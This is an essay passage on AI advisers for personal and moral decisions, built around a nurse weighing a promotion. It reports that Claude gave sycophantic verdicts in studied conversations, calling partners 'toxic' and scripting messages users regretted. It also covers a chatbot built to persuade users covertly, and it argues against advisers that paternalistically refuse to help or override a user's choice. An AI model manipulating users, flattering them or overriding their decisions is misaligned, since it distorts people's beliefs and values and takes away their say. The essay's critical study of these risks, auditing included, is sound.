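Yang, in *Against Moral Deference*, is more optimistic than Eisikovits and Feldman. Yang argues that machines can take over tiring lower-level tasks, leaving people more attention for difficult moral questions, and that people can learn from each disagreement with a machine. Yang also thinks people have a decisive incentive to keep the final say because machines can't bear responsibility. That incentive is probably weaker than Yang suggests, since many people are glad to avoid responsibility. For example, a hospital manager who refuses someone leave may be glad that the system recommended the refusal.

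### Designs that leave room for thought

Whether people keep thinking may depend on how the product is designed. Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, examined 134 interactive systems from the past 30 years and asked what each would lack as a tool for helping people reflect. Akhtar turned the recurring gaps into seven desirable qualities, including letting people set the pace, leaving them room to interpret things for themselves, and protecting their idle time.

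Two people then scored every system from 0 to 2 on each quality. No system was strong on all seven, and only 20 met Akhtar's definition of reflective computing. The system set the pace in 51 designs. Seventy-four designs supported only momentary use, and only 12 helped people do more than describe their experience. Persuasive technology and systems for working with AI scored lowest. Designs that let people set the pace scored much higher, even after Akhtar adjusted for differences in form and design tradition (odds ratio 13.5).

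These scores describe the designs and don't measure whether anyone thought better after using them. Akhtar also chose the systems as notable examples instead of sampling them at random, so the review is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence that they work. Akhtar recalls rehearsing a question while waiting outside a professor's office as a student. Nobody has to wait or rehearse with a chatbot that answers at any hour. An adviser could bring back some of that rehearsal by asking the nurse to write down a provisional answer before it gave its own. The nurse could then compare the two, as heeding requires. The adviser could also return to the question a week later. Akhtar thinks slowness is valuable only when people choose it, so a nurse with a form due in the morning should be able to skip these steps.

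### Wise advice can be hard to check

Comparing reasons is possible only if the adviser can give them. Delaney's essay, *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, argues that a wise adviser often couldn't explain its advice, because wisdom is mostly intuition. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has one part that was trained on a vast number of games and almost instantly picks out promising moves, and another that searches through what might follow. Delaney thinks wisdom resembles the first part, which can show which moves it favours but not why. People, too, may find a stranger suspicious without knowing the reason, and they may make up any reasons they give later.

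Delaney would therefore rather have a "Peter Singer AI" than a "Dalai Lama AI". The first would work out what widely shared moral intuitions imply, in steps that people can check, while the second would offer insights that people had to take on faith. People would keep making the overall moral judgements themselves, at least until they had very good grounds for trusting the machine.

Good and bad intuitions can look the same from the outside. If an adviser tells the nurse "you would regret this job" and can't say why, it may have recognised a pattern in many similar cases, or it may have absorbed a prejudice about parents who become managers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein hold that people develop skilled intuition only in regular environments with enough opportunity to learn. The game of Go meets both conditions, but an adviser that has discussed thousands of promotions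 without finding out how they turned out has had little chance to learn from them.

However, explicit reasoning is harder to check than it seems. Suppose an argument for staying on the ward has 20 independent premises, each 95 per cent likely to be true. The nurse might reasonably accept each one, but the chance that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The premises about what matters would also rest on intuition, as they do in Delaney's preferred system. As Johnson and colleagues point out, the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. One reader who agreed with Delaney concluded that developers should make written reasoning reflect how models actually reach their answers before improving what models can do without it.

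Delaney's objection also applies much more to an adviser's verdicts than to its questions. The nurse can benefit from being asked who takes the calls at night without trusting the adviser. If something about the offer resembles cases that went badly, the adviser can ask why the last manager left, and the nurse can find out. A hunch can justify a question, but a recommendation needs reasons the nurse can examine. Refusing to help or overriding the nurse on a hunch would be worse still, because the nurse would have no reasons to dispute.

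### When help becomes steering

An adviser can influence people through its questions as well as its answers, even if nobody intends it to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, counted people as disempowered to the extent that they had false beliefs, made value judgements that were not authentically their own, or acted against their values.

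One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Since a transcript seldom shows what someone really values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, but also looked for signs that it had happened, such as regret. The nurse's entries in the table are illustrations.

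| What could go wrong | How it might happen to the nurse | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms a baseless suspicion that colleagues are plotting | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Inauthentic value judgements | The nurse lets Claude decide what a good parent owes the children | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions against one's values | The nurse sends a harsh message to a sister exactly as Claude wrote it | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

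These rates are low, but for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000. The risk was also greatest on the topics a wise adviser would mostly deal with. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

In some of the worst conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave them, without asking what they valued in a relationship. Users had usually asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. Other users sent messages Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Yet in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. This fits the sycophancy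 experiments, in which people preferred replies that flattered them.

The researchers found no inauthentic value judgements, but this is not very reassuring. They could detect one only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation, and most people who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret. On the other hand, a potential for harm is not the same as actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which medicine manages through training and professional duties. They also did not compare Claude with friends and relatives, who also call people's partners toxic.

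Their rating scale suggests a reply to the objection. It rates a conversation as having no potential to distort value judgements when Claude helps someone clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. If that is right, the danger comes from giving verdicts and writing scripts, and an adviser can discuss values without doing either. But it is right partly by definition, because the scale is based on the assumption that clarifying values doesn't change them.

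### Deliberate persuasion

A company could also steer people on purpose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of normal use, some voters got a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, raising the subject whenever it could do so naturally. The other voters used an unmodified version, and some of that group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

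The covert version changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error. On a more sensitive three-question scale, its effect was very small but just detectable. The single open conversation changed support by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It brought up basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned, although the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. When it argued its case, it did so briefly. People were also slightly more likely to feel that it was biased, and less willing to keep using it.

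This result is reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into conversations about something else, but it is less relevant to advisers. People who consult an adviser about their values raise the subject themselves, so the adviser would always have the chance to influence them that the chatbot in the experiment rarely had. Velez and colleagues also gave people an incentive to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented the subject either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version shifted views by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. The nurse's love for the children is presumably harder to change than an opinion about basic income, which many people have hardly thought about. But the chatbot that shifted people's moral judgements suggests that values can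 change too.

Requiring an adviser to be open about its aims would not be enough either. People in the open conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they changed their minds anyway. It moved supporters of basic income against it and opponents towards it. Its arguments may have been good, but it chose its side only because the person held the opposite view. An adviser that argued the nurse out of the management post would not have shown that the post was wrong for the nurse, since it could perhaps have argued for the post just as successfully.

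A better safeguard is to have outsiders test the adviser. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could detect a change by repeatedly sending it the same prompts. Auditors could give the nurse's adviser hundreds of similar cases and check whether it favours management more often when a hospital is paying for it. They should also count how often it asks about each topic, because an adviser could steer people just by never mentioning the children.

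### When the adviser knows better

Suppose the adviser has passed every audit and correctly predicts that the nurse will regret the new job. Overriding the nurse for the nurse's own good would still be paternalism. John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty*. He thought a passer-by may pull back someone who is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe if there is no time to warn them, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the passer-by should warn the person and let them decide.

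The nurse's decision is like the decision to cross the risky bridge, because there is plenty of time for a warning and the nurse may think the job worth the risk of regret. Since the adviser knows more, it has reason to state its warning clearly, with the evidence, and the nurse has reason to listen, but the adviser has no right to decide. The nurse's later gratitude wouldn't justify overriding their decision either, since the life the adviser chose might have produced that gratitude.

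Refusing to help is harder to judge. It would usually leave the nurse free to apply anyway, just as a friend who won't help write a resignation letter doesn't stop anyone from resigning. But if the hospital accepted applications only through that system, refusing would amount to overriding the nurse's choice. The reason for the refusal matters too. If the nurse wanted to invent a qualification, the adviser could refuse for the sake of the hospital and its patients, which is not paternalism. Refusing to help with an honest application because the job would be bad for the nurse is paternalism, even if the nurse can easily apply some other way.

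Sharma and colleagues go further and warn against an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's, "however well-intentioned". They think people have to discover their own values, which rules out overriding the nurse and also makes some kinds of advice doubtful. If the AI told the nurse that bedside care matters more than money, and the nurse were tired enough to accept it, the advice could replace the nurse's judgement almost as completely as overriding it would.

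### Whose idea of wisdom?

Even an adviser that never refuses or overrides the user needs some idea of what matters, and people disagree about that. Suppose the nurse wants the higher salary because their parents expect the eldest child to support them. An adviser might treat this as outside pressure and encourage the nurse to ask what they really want. The goal would also score lower on the self-concordance questionnaire for this reason. But the nurse may think that supporting one's parents is part of living well, and that the adviser is wrong to treat this duty as outside pressure.

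Piumsomboon (2026) takes such differences seriously in *Self++*, a design proposal for AI in virtual and augmented reality. In Māori models of health, for example, shared responsibility and ties between generations are conditions for flourishing. Piumsomboon therefore requires the system to make its influence visible and adapt as people change, rather than trying to list the correct values. People must be able to endorse or contest what the system proposes, and only they have the power to override.

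Piumsomboon argues that these rules also protect people from the three kinds of manipulation philosophers usually distinguish, which are bypassing someone's reasoning, tricking them and pressuring them. Nobody has tested the design, and Piumsomboon admits that it isn't neutral, since someone has to choose what to make visible. The design suits people who like to question things, but someone who thinks it wise to follow their elders or scripture may not want a machine that keeps inviting them to reconsider.

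Still, people with different values can accept rules about how to advise more easily than a list of what to value, and a devout nurse could tell the adviser to stop asking. The greater difficulty is scale, because a popular adviser with a slight bias towards putting career first would push millions of people the same way, while an aunt with that bias affects one family. Several advisers with different outlooks would help if people could switch between them easily.

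### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about a much larger transfer of decisions to AI. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball published an adapted version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were his own.

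A week later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" in life-critical cases. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had recently defended human control. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

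Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek) reported that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. He also pointed to his earlier writing in favour of democratic oversight. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Axios stood by its report.

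He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. He thinks every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

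The argument for self-driving cars doesn't extend to the nurse's choice, though people who favour handing over some decisions often cite it. They argue that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. That is a strong argument about driving, because nearly everyone wants to arrive safely and anyone can count the crashes. In the nurse's case, people disagree about what would count as a good result, and the nurse may still be working it out.

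Amodei's distinction is useful, but it leaves out advice about what to aim for. An adviser that helps the nurse choose a job is neither governing anyone nor completing a task for the nurse. The nurse can still ignore the advice, but people can keep that right and lose the ability to use it well. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". If the nurse could no longer tell good advice from bad, the nurse would do whatever the adviser suggested, and the adviser would never need to refuse or override anything.
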